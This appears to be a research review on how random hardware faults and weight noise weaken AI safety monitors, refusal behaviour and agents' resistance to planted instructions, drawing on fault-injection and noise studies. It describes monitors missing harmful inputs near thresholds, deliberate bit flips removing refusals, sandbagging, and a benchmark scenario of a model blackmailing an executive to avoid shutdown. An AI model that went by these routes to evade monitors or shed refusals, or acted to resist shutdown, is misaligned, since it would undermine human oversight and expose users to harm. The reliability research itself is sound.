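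An image classifier picks the class with the highest score, while a monitor usually compares one score with a fixed threshold. Random flips in the last layer's binary weights shrink every score towards zero, by 10 percent on average if 5 percent of the weights are wrong. Class scores of 120 and 100 then fall to 108 and 90, and the classifier still picks the same class. But if a monitor flags anything that scores above 100, a harmful item that scored 105 before the flips will score 94.5 on average, so the monitor will usually miss it.

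Random flips push a binarized monitor towards "safe" if its threshold is positive and towards false alarms if its threshold is negative. A threshold of zero avoids both problems, but developers normally choose the threshold to keep false alarms at an acceptable level.

The image tests also used ordinary pictures, whereas people trying to get past a monitor adjust their inputs until they barely pass. These inputs lie close to the threshold, where a small disturbance is most likely to change the monitor's decision.

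### Malware detectors under single faults

There appears to be no published test of a guard classifier under random weight faults. Bacellar and colleagues tested small networks, including an anomaly detector for machine sounds, but the fullest evidence on detection comes from hardware malware detectors, which are small classifiers that monitor a processor's event counters for signs of malicious programs.

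Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues tested 18 types of trained detector, none of which was a binarized neural network. Each detector read between 2 and 16 counters. The researchers injected more than 450,000 faults, one at a time, and ran each damaged detector on the same 7,400 examples. Some faults flipped a bit in a stored number, and others held a decision inside the detector at one value.

The researchers call a fault an evasion fault if it lowers the detection rate by at least five percentage points, and a denial-of-service fault if it raises the false-alarm rate by at least five points without lowering detection that much. A silent fault changes both rates by less than 0.1 points. The table gives the average percentage of faults with each outcome for the three largest groups of detectors. The remaining faults either changed the rates by amounts between these limits or stopped the detector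 from giving a valid answer.

| Type of detector | Evasion | Denial of service | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 5.7 | 2.5 | 70.2 |
| Lists of rules | 5.4 | 3.2 | 65.4 |
| Weighted sums, including small neural networks | 14.3 | 16.3 | 30.9 |

The paper's abstract gives 5.3 percent evasion for the trees. On either figure, a single fault was much more likely to cause evasion in detectors that use weighted sums, the group closest to neural networks, than in trees. In one linear detector that reads four counters, 28 percent of the tested faults caused evasion, and one bit flip cut detection to zero. That detector has only a few weights, so each one strongly affects the result. A decision tree reading the same number of counters spreads its decision over many comparisons. Only 3.9 percent of its faults caused evasion, though the worst one cut detection from 97.0 to 36.9 percent.

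The comparison depends on whether one counts harm per fault or per device, because a lower risk per fault does not guarantee a lower risk per device. The tree has 3,910 places where a fault can occur, and about 150 of them cause evasion. The study counts only 25 in the linear detector, 7 of which cause evasion. If every place were equally likely to fail, the tree would suffer an evasion fault about 20 times as often as the linear detector. The true ratio may be different because the study flips only selected bits of real-valued weights.

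Using fewer counters reduces the resources a detector needs but can make it more fragile. For the linear detector, the share of faults that cause evasion rose from 18.8 percent with sixteen counters to 46.7 percent with two. Small size is therefore not an advantage in itself, because a small monitor suffers fewer faults but each one can do more damage.

Redundancy helped a great deal, because a single faulty detector could rarely change the result when ten voted with equal weight. Among small neural networks reading four counters, 22.6 percent of faults caused evasion in a single network, but none did in a group of ten. The group's detection rate was 63.6 percent after its worst fault, and no fault lowered the rate by as much as five points, so even the intact group must have missed more than 31 percent of the malware. Groups with unequal votes were less reliable, because a fault in a member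 with a large vote could still decide the outcome.

The many silent faults offer limited reassurance, because a fault can hide a particular family of malware from the detector without changing the overall rates. Small losses are also hard to measure. The researchers calculate that detecting a change of 0.1 points would take more than 70,000 labelled examples, and a monitor in use normally has no labels.

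### Uncertainty in binarized Bayesian networks

Some networks estimate how uncertain their answers are, which works as a kind of monitor because the system can pass doubtful cases to a person. Bayesian neural networks produce this estimate by treating their weights as uncertain. A common approximation runs the same input several times and uses dropout to switch off random parts of the network each time. The average of the results is the answer, and their variance is the estimate of uncertainty.

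Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues simulated binarized networks of this kind on CIFAR-10 in *Testing Spintronics Implemented Monte Carlo Dropout-Based Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024). The networks stored their one-bit weights in magnetic memory and processed each input 20 times. The researchers injected 1,000 random faults at each error rate. Accuracy withstood bit flips in up to 5 percent of the weights or stored activations, much as in ordinary binarized networks.

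The uncertainty estimates were more sensitive. The researchers recorded the normal range of uncertainty on a small set of test images and treated any network outside that range as faulty. This check caught at least 89 percent of the faults that noticeably reduced accuracy, and usually all of them. In some cases it caught every fault even when accuracy had fallen by only 0.3 percent. Uncertainty can therefore move outside its normal range when accuracy has barely dropped, so the accuracy of a binarized network does not show whether its uncertainty estimates are still right.

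The most worrying faults were in the circuits that switch parts of the network off at random. Fault rates of up to 20 percent in these circuits did not affect accuracy and generally did not affect uncertainty, but in two of the three designs some faults made the network overconfident. If all layers share one such circuit and it gets stuck, every run gives the same result and the uncertainty drops to zero. The network then keeps answering without indicating that any answer is uncertain.

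The researchers do not report how far uncertainty fell in the milder cases or how many wrong answers went undetected as a result. In *Enhancing Reliability of Neural Networks at the Edge* (2024), the same group, Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues, flipped bits in a binarized image classifier and measured accuracy. In another experiment, they used uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs and identified up to 78.95 percent of rotated images and 55.03 percent of images with added noise, but they did not repeat this experiment with flipped bits. Their *NeuSpin* (2024) reports detection of up to 100 percent of unfamiliar data for another binarized design, also with no mention of faults.

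### Monitors that look for hardware faults

Other researchers have built monitors to detect the faults themselves. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) attaches a small supervising network to an image classifier. The supervising network learns which classes the classifier tends to confuse and uses this to recognise mistakes caused by errors in the classifier's stored parameters. With single errors, it was right more than 90 percent of the time across five combinations of classifier and dataset.

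*Few-Shot Testing* (2024) describes a check that runs a single specially constructed input through the network and looks for an unusual spread in the output. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the check detected between 98.9 and 100 percent of bit-flip faults, depending on the error rate.

Both methods check a network for errors, and both depend on the checking part working. They look for the kind of damage that lowers accuracy in image classification, so a fault that weakened refusal but left ordinary answers intact might not trigger either of them.

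## Whether refusal is more fragile than accuracy

A model that had lost its refusals but still answered ordinary questions well would pass most checks for hardware damage. A short argument suggests that random errors should tend to produce such models:

1. Refusal depends on a small share of a model's weights.
2. Random errors reach those weights.
3. Errors there harm refusal more than errors elsewhere harm accuracy.

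If all three statements are true, refusal should fail first as errors build up. The evidence supports each of them only in part.

### How many weights refusal depends on

Developers usually train a base model on large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, a stage known as alignment. The difference between the weights before and after alignment should therefore contain most of what produces refusal.

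Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into the matching base model and counted how many refusals transferred. Their largest test used RealSafe-R1-7B as the safety-trained model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the base model. They chose 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refuses and the base model answers, and 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained model also refuses. They checked the answers by hand.

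The table shows how many prompts of each kind the mixed models refused. The shares of weights are calculated from Qwen2's layer sizes and exclude the embeddings.

| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Share of weights | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward matrices | 87% | 61 | 33 |
| All attention matrices | 13% | 8 | 2 |
| Second half of the layers | 50% | 44 | 7 |
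| First half of the layers | 50% | 24 | 4 |
| Five layers at the start, middle or end | 18% | 8 in each case | 0 |
| Feed-forward matrices of layers 8 to 11 | 12% | 13 | 1 |

Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is located mainly in the feed-forward matrices, especially in layers 8 to 11. The feed-forward matrices restored nearly eight times as many refusals as the attention matrices, but they also hold about seven times as many weights. The ratio of refusals was below four in three smaller tests on the same pair of models, and about eight for a second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, where the feed-forward matrices hold only about four times as many weights. These figures are weak evidence that a feed-forward weight matters more for refusal than an attention weight.

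Layers 8 to 11 are a similar case. The researchers added groups of four layers one at a time, always taking the group that restored the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals out of 100 with 12 percent of the weights, which is about what an even spread would give. They still came first in all six combinations of model and test set because the other groups restored only 4 to 11 each.

The highest number of refusals, 64, required six of the seven groups. In the Llama pair, no single group restored more than 2 refusals out of 30, while all eight groups together restored up to 21. Refusal is spread unevenly through these models, but it is not confined to one small part of them.

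Copying weights shows which ones can bring refusal into a model that lacks it, but it doesn't show how a fault would affect a model that already refuses, where the intact weights may or may not make up for the loss. The effect of combining layers is hard to predict even without faults. In five of the six searches, adding another group of safety-trained layers at some point lowered the number of refusals.

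Wei and colleagues (2024), whom Zong and colleagues cite, give a more precise figure. They removed and modified parts of models and estimated that about 3 percent of the weights are critical to safety.

### Whether those weights serve only refusal

Even if a small set of weights carries refusal, they may also carry other abilities. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

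The researchers extracted the main directions of the weight change that alignment produces, meaning the patterns that account for most of it. They did the same for models trained only on safe responses. They then trained models further, some on mathematics problems and some on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay along the main directions.

Those directions mattered for mathematics as well as for harmful behaviour, whereas directions specific to safety should matter more for harmful behaviour. Keeping the part along the main directions preserved more of both the improvement in mathematics and the harmfulness than keeping a part along random directions.

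The researchers also trained models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the main directions. This reduced both harmfulness and the gain in mathematics. The changes from safety training and harmful training were no more alike than other pairs of changes, although both act on refusal.

The two studies can both be right because they asked different questions. Zong and colleagues asked where in the network the relevant weights are, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether any set of directions serves safety alone. Layers 8 to 11 could matter for both refusal and mathematics. Zong and colleagues cannot rule this out because they did not measure general abilities.

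If the same weights support refusal and ordinary answers, a hardware fault in them tends to damage both, which makes a selective failure less likely. However, the finding covers only linear directions, and a model could separate refusal from other abilities in a more complicated way.

### How random errors reach a small region

If random errors flip each weight with probability p, then on average a fraction p of the critical weights will be flipped, the same as for the other weights. Having few critical weights does not raise this fraction.

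With fewer critical weights, the share that is wrong varies more between devices. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of critical weights.

If a model has eight billion one-bit weights and 3 percent of them are critical, it has 240 million critical weights. At a bit error rate of 0.1 percent, about 240,000 of these are wrong on a typical device, with a standard deviation of about 490 across devices. Every device has practically the same amount of damage, so concentration on this scale makes no difference.

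Now suppose only 1,000 weights are critical. At the same error rate, a device has one critical error on average. About 37 percent of devices have none, 26 percent have two or more, and 2 percent have four or more.

If each critical error removed an equal share of a model's refusals, the average loss would be the same whether refusal depended on few weights or many, but devices would differ more with few. Damage often has a threshold, though, and then this variation can affect the average too. For example, assume that refusal fails once a fifth of the critical weights are wrong, and that the bit error rate is 1 percent. With 1,000 critical weights, the average is 10 errors and failure takes 200, which practically never happens. With ten critical weights, failure takes only two errors, which happens on about four devices in 1,000.

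If 3 percent of the weights are critical, a single randomly placed fault has a 97 percent chance of missing them. Even if every hit removed all refusals, the average refusal rate across devices would fall by only 3 percent of its normal value. A study that reported only that average would make the model look robust, although 3 devices in 100 had stopped refusing.

General ability also has weak points. In the 8-bit model that Liu and Chen tested, flipping a single bit could ruin all of the model's output if the bit belonged to a weight that multiplies one unusually large activation. A small critical region therefore makes refusal more fragile than general ability only if the weak points for general ability are fewer or harder to hit.

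An error outside the critical region can also affect it. A wrong weight in an early layer passes errors to every later layer, including those that matter most for refusal.

Developers could find the critical weights and protect them, as Gao and colleagues did for text classification, but if they then retrained the model, they might be protecting the wrong layers. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) disturbed models' internal signals and found that the layer most vulnerable to unsafe responses was not a stable property of a model, and that it moved after training meant to make the model more robust. They chose their disturbances instead of drawing them at random, so the result does not show which layer a random fault would harm most.

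They also found that some inputs were vulnerable no matter which layer was disturbed. For those inputs, an error's size matters more than its position.

### Random noise in the weights

The most direct comparison of refusal with other abilities comes from studies that add random noise to all the weights instead of flipping bits. They show how far the weights can move in a random direction before each behaviour fails.

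In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly perturbed the weights of four open models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. For each layer, they drew a random direction, scaled it to the layer's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), and added a fraction α of it to the weights. At α = 0.2, the weights change by 20 percent of the norm. They gave each altered model 80 harmful requests and counted answers without refusal phrases as successful attacks.

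Refusal stayed at its normal level while the noise was small, then fell almost all at once as the noise grew. Peng and colleagues called the flat region a safety basin. All four models had one, and it was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. The curve had a similar shape when they used a different set of harmful requests or replaced the keyword count with a classifier.

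The researchers also tested Llama-2-7B on algebra, American history and foreign policy. Scores in these subjects changed gradually, with no flat region followed by a sudden drop. In two subjects the model did slightly better with a little noise than without any.

On its own, this looks like good evidence that refusal fails in a different way from ability. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on ordinary prompts also stayed low until α exceeded 0.4, so over a range of noise levels it still wrote fluently but no longer refused.

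*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in more recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion weights. Refusal, basic knowledge, mathematics and programming all had basins, meaning that each ability stayed nearly constant over a range of noise and then dropped.

The basin for refusal was as large as the one for basic knowledge in Llama and Qwen, but significantly smaller in Mistral. Programming was less tolerant than basic knowledge in Llama and Qwen, so at least one ordinary ability failed before refusal did in both models.

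In Qwen2.5-7B, safety and accuracy began to decline at similar noise levels. The researchers added noise with the same standard deviation to every weight and raised that standard deviation in steps of 0.0005. The safety score stayed at 1 up to 0.001, while mathematics stayed at 0.84 and basic knowledge at 0.76 for one step more, up to 0.0015. At 0.003, the average safety score was at least 0.9, a loss of no more than 10 percent, and programming had fallen from 0.88 to 0.80, a loss of about 9 percent. At 0.006, the model solved none of the programming problems.

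### Why the two studies differ

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to scoring. They say that Peng and colleagues measured ability with probability-based scores, which change smoothly, while both studies measured refusal by judging a finished answer as safe or unsafe.

Whether refusal appears to fail suddenly or gradually can depend only on how it is measured. Suppose a model gives a refusal a probability of 95 percent and noise lowers this to 60 percent. If the model always writes the most likely answer, it still refuses, so a count of refusals does not change, but a score based on the probability changes a lot. When further noise pushes the probability below 50 percent, the count drops from one to zero.

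Chen and colleagues support this with their own test. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B by probabilities instead of finished answers, its basin became a smooth curve. Their explanation fits the margins in binarized classifiers, where a neuron's sum can change a lot without changing its output. But they think a threshold doesn't fully explain basins, because the altered models often worded their answers differently and still reached the right result.

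Other differences may contribute. Peng and colleagues tested one model's ability in three school subjects, and scaled the noise to each layer. Chen and colleagues used one noise level for the whole network, so layers with small weights changed more relative to their size.

When both behaviours are scored the same way, refusal is not generally more fragile than accuracy. Refusal tolerated random noise about as well as basic knowledge did in two models, and less well in one. This is better evidence than the contrast in the 2024 study, but three models are too few to show which case is typical.

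Task difficulty also makes it harder to give a general answer. Chen and colleagues found that easier tasks tend to have wider basins. Both studies relied mainly on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests that a well-trained model refuses easily. A model might stop refusing borderline requests at lower noise levels than openly harmful ones, just as it loses harder knowledge before easier knowledge.

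How well an intact model refuses also does not predict how much noise it tolerates. Peng and colleagues tested four models on 520 requests, and with intact weights each had an attack success rate of 2.5 percent or less. But the models' basins differed in width and depth. The researchers summarize these differences in a score from 0 to 100, which measures how far below total failure the altered models stay on average. Llama-3-8B scored highest and Vicuna-7B lowest.

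The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. An early version of Mistral-7B scored 74 with its usual system prompt and 21 without one. Part of the drop may occur because even the intact model refuses less without the prompt. Either way, two devices with the same weights and damage could behave differently if their operators gave them different system prompts.

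Rare failures can also occur when average results are good. Chen and colleagues found with 99 percent confidence that, for small enough noise, more than 90 percent of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score exactly unchanged, but up to a tenth might still have changed it. In Liu and Chen's test, only 5.2 percent of the error patterns ruined an 8-bit model.

### Directions that harm refusal alone

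The effect of a change in the weights depends on its direction as well as its size. Peng and colleagues give sample answers from Llama-2-7B after moving its weights by 25 percent of their norm in opposite directions. In one direction, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem but complied with a harmful request. In the other, it refused the harmful request but failed to solve the arithmetic problem. These examples show that either behaviour can fail first, but two examples are too few to show which usually does.

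Moving a model's weights in some directions reliably affects either refusal or accuracy more than the other. Chen and colleagues followed the path that a model's weights take when further training teaches it to comply with harmful requests. Refusal collapsed quickly along that path, while basic knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed intact.

A milder version of the same pattern appeared with training data that contained no openly harmful requests. One dataset contained programming answers with hidden security flaws, and another contained sound answers to the same prompts. The model lost its refusals much sooner when moved along the direction of the flawed answers than along that of the sound ones, though its basic knowledge was equally stable in both directions.

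These results limit what follows from the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found. Even if refusal and ability share their main directions, a model can lose one and keep the other, so the third statement in the argument is possible. But random errors are unlikely to follow a direction that separates the two, because a model with billions of weights has billions of independent directions, and a random change is almost at right angles to any particular one.

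Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst possible direction. Even a very small step along it destroyed refusal and every other ability in all three models. Likewise, a few deliberately chosen bit flips can remove a model's refusals.

Noise can also make a model safer. Some harmful prompts work only because someone has tuned them to a particular model. Peng and colleagues tried six such prompts, made by other researchers, on Llama-2-7B, and four got past the intact model. Slightly altered versions of the model resisted the prompts much better. Some small changes to Vicuna-7B's weights also made it refuse more requests when it had no system prompt.

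Six prompts are a very small sample, and people could tune new prompts to work on many altered versions of the model. But the result shows why a fault test should include more than one kind of harmful input. A fault that weakens refusal of plain requests could also break a manipulation that depends on the exact weights.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* uses the same procedure of adding random noise to the weights to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. Ordinary models got worse in a predictable way as the noise increased, whereas sandbagging models responded anomalously. Refusal is also a trained habit of holding back something the model can do, so it might respond to noise differently from the underlying ability. The study is only a parallel, because sandbagging and refusal may work differently inside a model.

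### Noise in the activations

Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added random noise to models' activations and found that harmful output rose by up to 27 percent, while step-by-step reasoning remained largely intact.

The argument predicts this pattern, but how serious it is depends on the starting rate and on whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If a model complies with 10 percent of harmful requests, a relative increase of 27 percent raises this to 12.7 percent, while an increase of 27 percentage points raises it to 37 percent. The reported increase is also a maximum, so other models or settings showed smaller effects.

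Activation noise does not simulate a damaged memory chip well. A corrupted weight stays wrong in the same way for every token, while noise varies from one calculation to the next. Noise also changes many values slightly, whereas a hardware fault in a calculation usually changes one value, sometimes by a lot. The result is therefore more relevant to hardware that computes imprecisely throughout than to a few flipped bits in storage.

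Reasoning may also recover from faults more easily than refusal does. Sun and colleagues found that models recovered more often when they wrote out their reasoning, because later steps could correct a wrong token. A refusal often depends on the first few words of an answer, so if noise turns those words into the start of a helpful reply, the model may continue with that reply. Neither study tested this explanation for refusal, but it suggests how refusal could be fragile even if no small group of weights controls it.

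### An illustration: bit flips measured as noise

We can express bit flips on the same scale as the noise Peng and colleagues used, as an illustration rather than a prediction.

Take a layer with N binary weights, each +1 or −1. The sum of their squares is N, so the norm is √N. Flipping a fraction p of the weights changes pN of them by 2 each. The squares of these changes add up to 4pN, so the change has a norm of 2√(pN). Dividing by √N gives:

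relative change = 2√p

As a fraction of its norm, the layer changes by twice the square root of the bit error rate, so even rare flips add up to a sizeable change. The change is 20 percent at an error rate of 1 percent, about 6 percent at 0.1 percent, and 2 percent at 0.01 percent.

Llama-2-7B complied with a harmful request after a change of 25 percent in one direction and refused it after the same change in the other. A change of that size corresponds to a bit error rate of about 1.6 percent. Peng and colleagues describe their models as completely broken beyond 50 percent, which corresponds to 6.25 percent. For several reasons, these figures might not mean that a binary-weight language model loses its refusals at an error rate between 1 and 6 percent.

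The most important difference is training. Llama-2-7B learned to rely on the exact sizes of its weights, which noise alters. A binary network has learned to work with signs alone and may have larger margins. Hirtzlin and colleagues tested a binarized CIFAR-10 network at an error rate of 1 percent, which amounts to the same 20 percent change in the weights, and its accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Refusal might not hold up equally well, but the result shows that the size of a change is, by itself, a poor predictor of the damage.

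Flips also concentrate the change in fewer weights. Noise shifts every weight a little, while a 1 percent error rate reverses one weight in 100. The two disturb a neuron's sum by about the same amount when its inputs are all of similar size, but this no longer holds when there are outlier activations, which are much larger than the rest.

In a neuron with 1,000 inputs, 999 of size 1 and one of size 30, noise of 20 percent disturbs the sum with a standard deviation of about 9 on every device. If weights instead flip at a rate of 1 percent, the large input's weight stays intact on 99 devices in 100, and flips in the other weights disturb the sum with a standard deviation of only about 6. On the remaining device, the large input's weight flips, which changes the sum by 60. Flips therefore do less harm than noise on most devices and much more on a few.

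The illustration also leaves out the floating-point scales in models such as Bonsai. One wrong exponent bit in a scale can change a whole group of weights by far more than the group's norm.

The noise levels in the study by Chen and colleagues do not translate directly into flip rates, because a standard deviation of 0.001 is a larger change for a layer with small weights than for one with large weights.

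### Rounding the weights to fewer bits

Quantization changes a model's weights before any fault occurs. The table gives the size of this change for normally distributed weights when each is rounded to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, with the spacing chosen to minimize the total error.

| Bits per weight | Change as a share of the norm |
|---|---|
| 8 | about 1% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 3 | 19% |
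| 2 | 34% |
| 1 | 60% |

Rounding to 8 bits is a small change by the standards of the noise studies, but rounding to one bit changes the weights more than the random noise that left all four models in the 2024 study completely broken. Simply replacing each weight of a finished language model with its sign times a common scale would therefore probably destroy both refusal and general ability.

Rounding differs from random noise, so the table is only a rough guide. Practical methods give each small group of weights its own scale, which reduces the error. Some also choose the rounded values to minimize changes in the model's outputs on a sample of text. If that sample contains no harmful requests, the method does not directly optimize for preserving refusal.

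Every copy of a quantized model also contains the same rounding errors, so a developer can test the finished model once and learn what the rounding has done to all copies. Random faults differ between devices, so for those the developer can estimate only how often refusal will fail.

Models with one-bit weights need training that takes the rounding into account, and this training can also affect refusal. Qi and colleagues (2023) further trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on ordinary instructions and answers. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent after one pass through the data, although the data was meant to make the model more useful. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues found that the basins were narrower in the direction of such training than in random directions.

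A binary-weight model made from a larger one may therefore refuse less than the original before any of its bits flip. An average benchmark score, such as the one PrismML reports for its one-bit Bonsai 27B, cannot show how much of the original's tendency to refuse remains. To measure how hardware faults affect a binary-weight model's refusals, researchers would have to compare the damaged model with the same binary model before the damage, not with the 16-bit model it came from.

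## Tests of safety behaviour under random weight faults

Rubey and colleagues tested agents by flipping bits in their stored weights instead of adding noise. For each faulty run, they picked one weight at random, flipped two of its bits and left the error in place until the agent finished. They introduced no faults into the agent software, the tools or the simulated environment.

The study used 218 tasks from three benchmarks. Each task had 8 to 13 runs without a fault and 15 to 25 with one, for a total of 6,814 runs. Each faulty run had its own randomly chosen fault. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The safety results also cover Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B. None of the three is a binarized network, and one damaged weight among 27 billion is a far lower error rate than binarized image classifiers have tolerated.

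### The three benchmarks

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can turn smart-home commands into the right device operations. It has more than 170,000 commands for 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. Some commands refer to a device or function that the home does not have, and the model should respond to these with an error message. Li and colleagues regard carrying out such commands as a safety risk, because a model that guesses what the user meant might unlock a door or switch on a kitchen appliance.

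*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests resistance to planted instructions. It combines 97 user tasks with a range of attacker goals to make 629 test cases in four suites, covering office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. In the Slack suite, for example, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague whose address is on her website, while an attacker wants it to send someone a phishing link. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did what each of them wanted. A model judge would be less reliable, because the planted text might mislead it too.

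Agentic Misalignment (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model acts against the organisation that uses it. In its best-known scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that it has the means to blackmail him. This benchmark and HomeBench allow the model only one response per task, while an AgentDojo agent can take several turns and correct earlier mistakes.

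### Planted instructions and harmful actions

On average, the faults barely changed how often agents obeyed planted instructions. Harmful actions became more common in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly less common in the other two models. The table gives percentages without and with faults.

| Measure | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Granite4.1-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: agent obeyed the attacker | 32.7 → 32.5 | 2.6 → 3.0 | 51.3 → 49.7 |
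| AgentDojo: agent completed the user's task | 56.0 → 52.3 | 51.0 → 57.0 | 32.0 → 28.4 |
| Agentic Misalignment: harmful action | 33.3 → 42.2 | 5.6 → 3.4 | 5.6 → 4.5 |
| Agentic Misalignment: classifier found harmful behaviour | 38.9 → 46.7 | 11.1 → 6.7 | 5.6 → 4.5 |

On HomeBench, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 75.6 to 71.4 percent. Rubey and colleagues do not give separate figures for valid and invalid commands, so the drop could come from failing to carry out valid commands, failing to reject invalid ones, or both.

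The distinction matters because about 63 percent of the commands in HomeBench's test set contain at least one invalid operation. Models with similar overall scores can also differ widely in how well they reject these operations. In the original tests by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B given four worked examples both scored 56.4 percent overall, but DeepSeek-R1 rejected 84 percent of invalid single-device commands, compared with 69 percent for Qwen2.5-32B.

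### Ordinary variation between runs

Agents often get different results when they repeat the same task, even on sound hardware. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied when the models always chose the most likely token, because the software that runs the models does not always calculate in the same way.

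A power analysis estimates how much data a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. According to the power analysis in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a two-point gain on the same 500 tasks takes about 9 runs, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

Results vary more on benchmarks with fewer tasks. Rubey and colleagues do not state how many runs each percentage is based on. The fault-free rates for Agentic Misalignment are all multiples of one-eighteenth, and the rates with faults are consistent with about 90 runs per model, so this benchmark probably contributed 18 scenarios. That would give the study's total of 218 tasks if the other two benchmarks contributed 100 each.

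On this reading, Qwen3.6-27B took a harmful action in 6 of 18 runs without a fault and 38 of 90 with one. The difference is 9 points, with a standard error of about 12. Even if the fault-free rate were known to be exactly one-third and faults had no effect, the rate in 90 runs would differ from one-third by at least this much, in either direction, nearly one time in ten.

The classifier's results add little support because it scores the same runs. The decreases in the other two models are even weaker evidence, because each model's fault-free rate of harmful actions was 5.6 percent, which would be one run out of 18.

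These calculations treat every run as independent. If some scenarios nearly always lead to harm and others never do, the results vary less than the calculations assume, and comparing them scenario by scenario might detect smaller effects. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation.

Their AgentDojo results also suggest how large chance differences can be. Qwen3.8-27B's task completion rate was six percentage points higher with faults than without. Much of this gain is probably due to chance, because random damage is unlikely to improve an agent's performance.

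### Counting only completed tasks

The attack success rates in the table count only pairs of runs in which the agent completed the user's task both with and without the fault.

AgentDojo's original results support this restriction, which prevents a broken agent from being counted as safe. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tend to be easier to attack, and they suggest that weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they try.

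But the restriction can also hide harm. Suppose an agent completes the user's task in 100 test cases and also obeys the attacker in 33 of them. A fault then makes it abandon the user's task and obey the attacker in ten of the other 67 cases. Attack success rises from 33 to 43 percent, but the comparison drops those ten pairs because the damaged agent did not complete the task. In the remaining 90 pairs, both versions obey the attacker 33 times, so the fault appears to have no effect.

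The restriction also excludes much of the data. With faults, Qwen3.6-27B completed 52.3 percent of its tasks and Granite4.1-30B completed 28.4 percent, so at least 47 percent of the first model's pairs and 71 percent of the second's were excluded. The nearly unchanged averages cover only agents that still work after a fault, on tasks they can do, and don't show how often a damaged agent obeys an attacker across all its tasks.

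### One fault replayed on every task

An average over many faults can also hide the effect of a single one. Rubey and colleagues chose one random two-bit fault that had led Qwen3.6-27B to obey a planted instruction, put it back into the model, and ran the model on all their AgentDojo test cases.

Attack success rose from 31 to 43 percent, while the share of user tasks completed went from 56 to 58 percent. In the Slack suite, attack success rose from 57 to 92 percent. A company whose server had this fault would see an agent that completed about as many tasks as before.

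The strength of this evidence depends on details that the study does not report. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 test cases, which would mean about 12 more successful attacks. If 12 cases went from safe to unsafe and none went the other way, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If 30 became unsafe and 18 became safe, the net change would be the same, but chance alone would produce a change that large roughly one time in ten. The Slack result is more striking, but it is the largest change among the four suites, and the largest of four changes can look striking by chance.

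Based on the replay, a random two-bit fault can probably weaken an agent's resistance to attack without making it worse at its job. The replay can't be used to estimate how common such faults are, because the researchers picked this one after seeing it cause a failure. They do not say how many other faults caused failures or what happened when those were replayed.

The averages could also miss harmful faults. If a quarter of all faults raised attack success by 12 percentage points and the rest had no effect, the average would rise by only three points. If 250 pairs of runs qualified for the comparison and the attack's outcome changed in one pair in ten, the standard error would be about two points, so the study could easily miss that rise. Harmful faults could also be much rarer, or other faults could cancel out their effect by making agents more resistant.

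Estimating how common they are would require testing many faults that were not selected for their effects. Liu and Chen counted how often such faults make general ability collapse, but there appears to be no similar count for attack success or refusal.

### Recovery from faulty outputs

Agents that run for several turns can sometimes correct the mistakes a fault causes. Rubey and colleagues looked at token storms (endless repetition of a single token) and malformed tool calls (calls that do not follow the tool's required format) in AgentDojo. The table gives percentages for runs with faults.

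| Model | Token storms | Malformed tool calls | Task completed despite a malformed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3 | 11.0 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3 | 61.4 | 25.9 |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

No agent recovered from a token storm, because the output contained no valid action and AgentDojo ended the run. After a malformed call, some agents noticed that nothing had changed in the simulated accounts and tried again. Others compared their call with the tool's description and corrected the format.

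The paper describes the second column both as a share of runs and as a share of all tool calls, but only the share of tool calls fits the other results. If 61.4 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's runs had contained a malformed call and it had completed the task in only 25.9 percent of those runs, it could have completed at most 54.5 percent of its tasks overall, but it completed 57 percent.

Rubey and colleagues do not report how often the intact models make malformed calls. With faults, Qwen3.8-27B makes so many malformed calls, yet succeeds at its tasks so often, that many of these errors probably were not caused by the faults. If so, its recoveries may reflect an ordinary ability to correct its own formatting.

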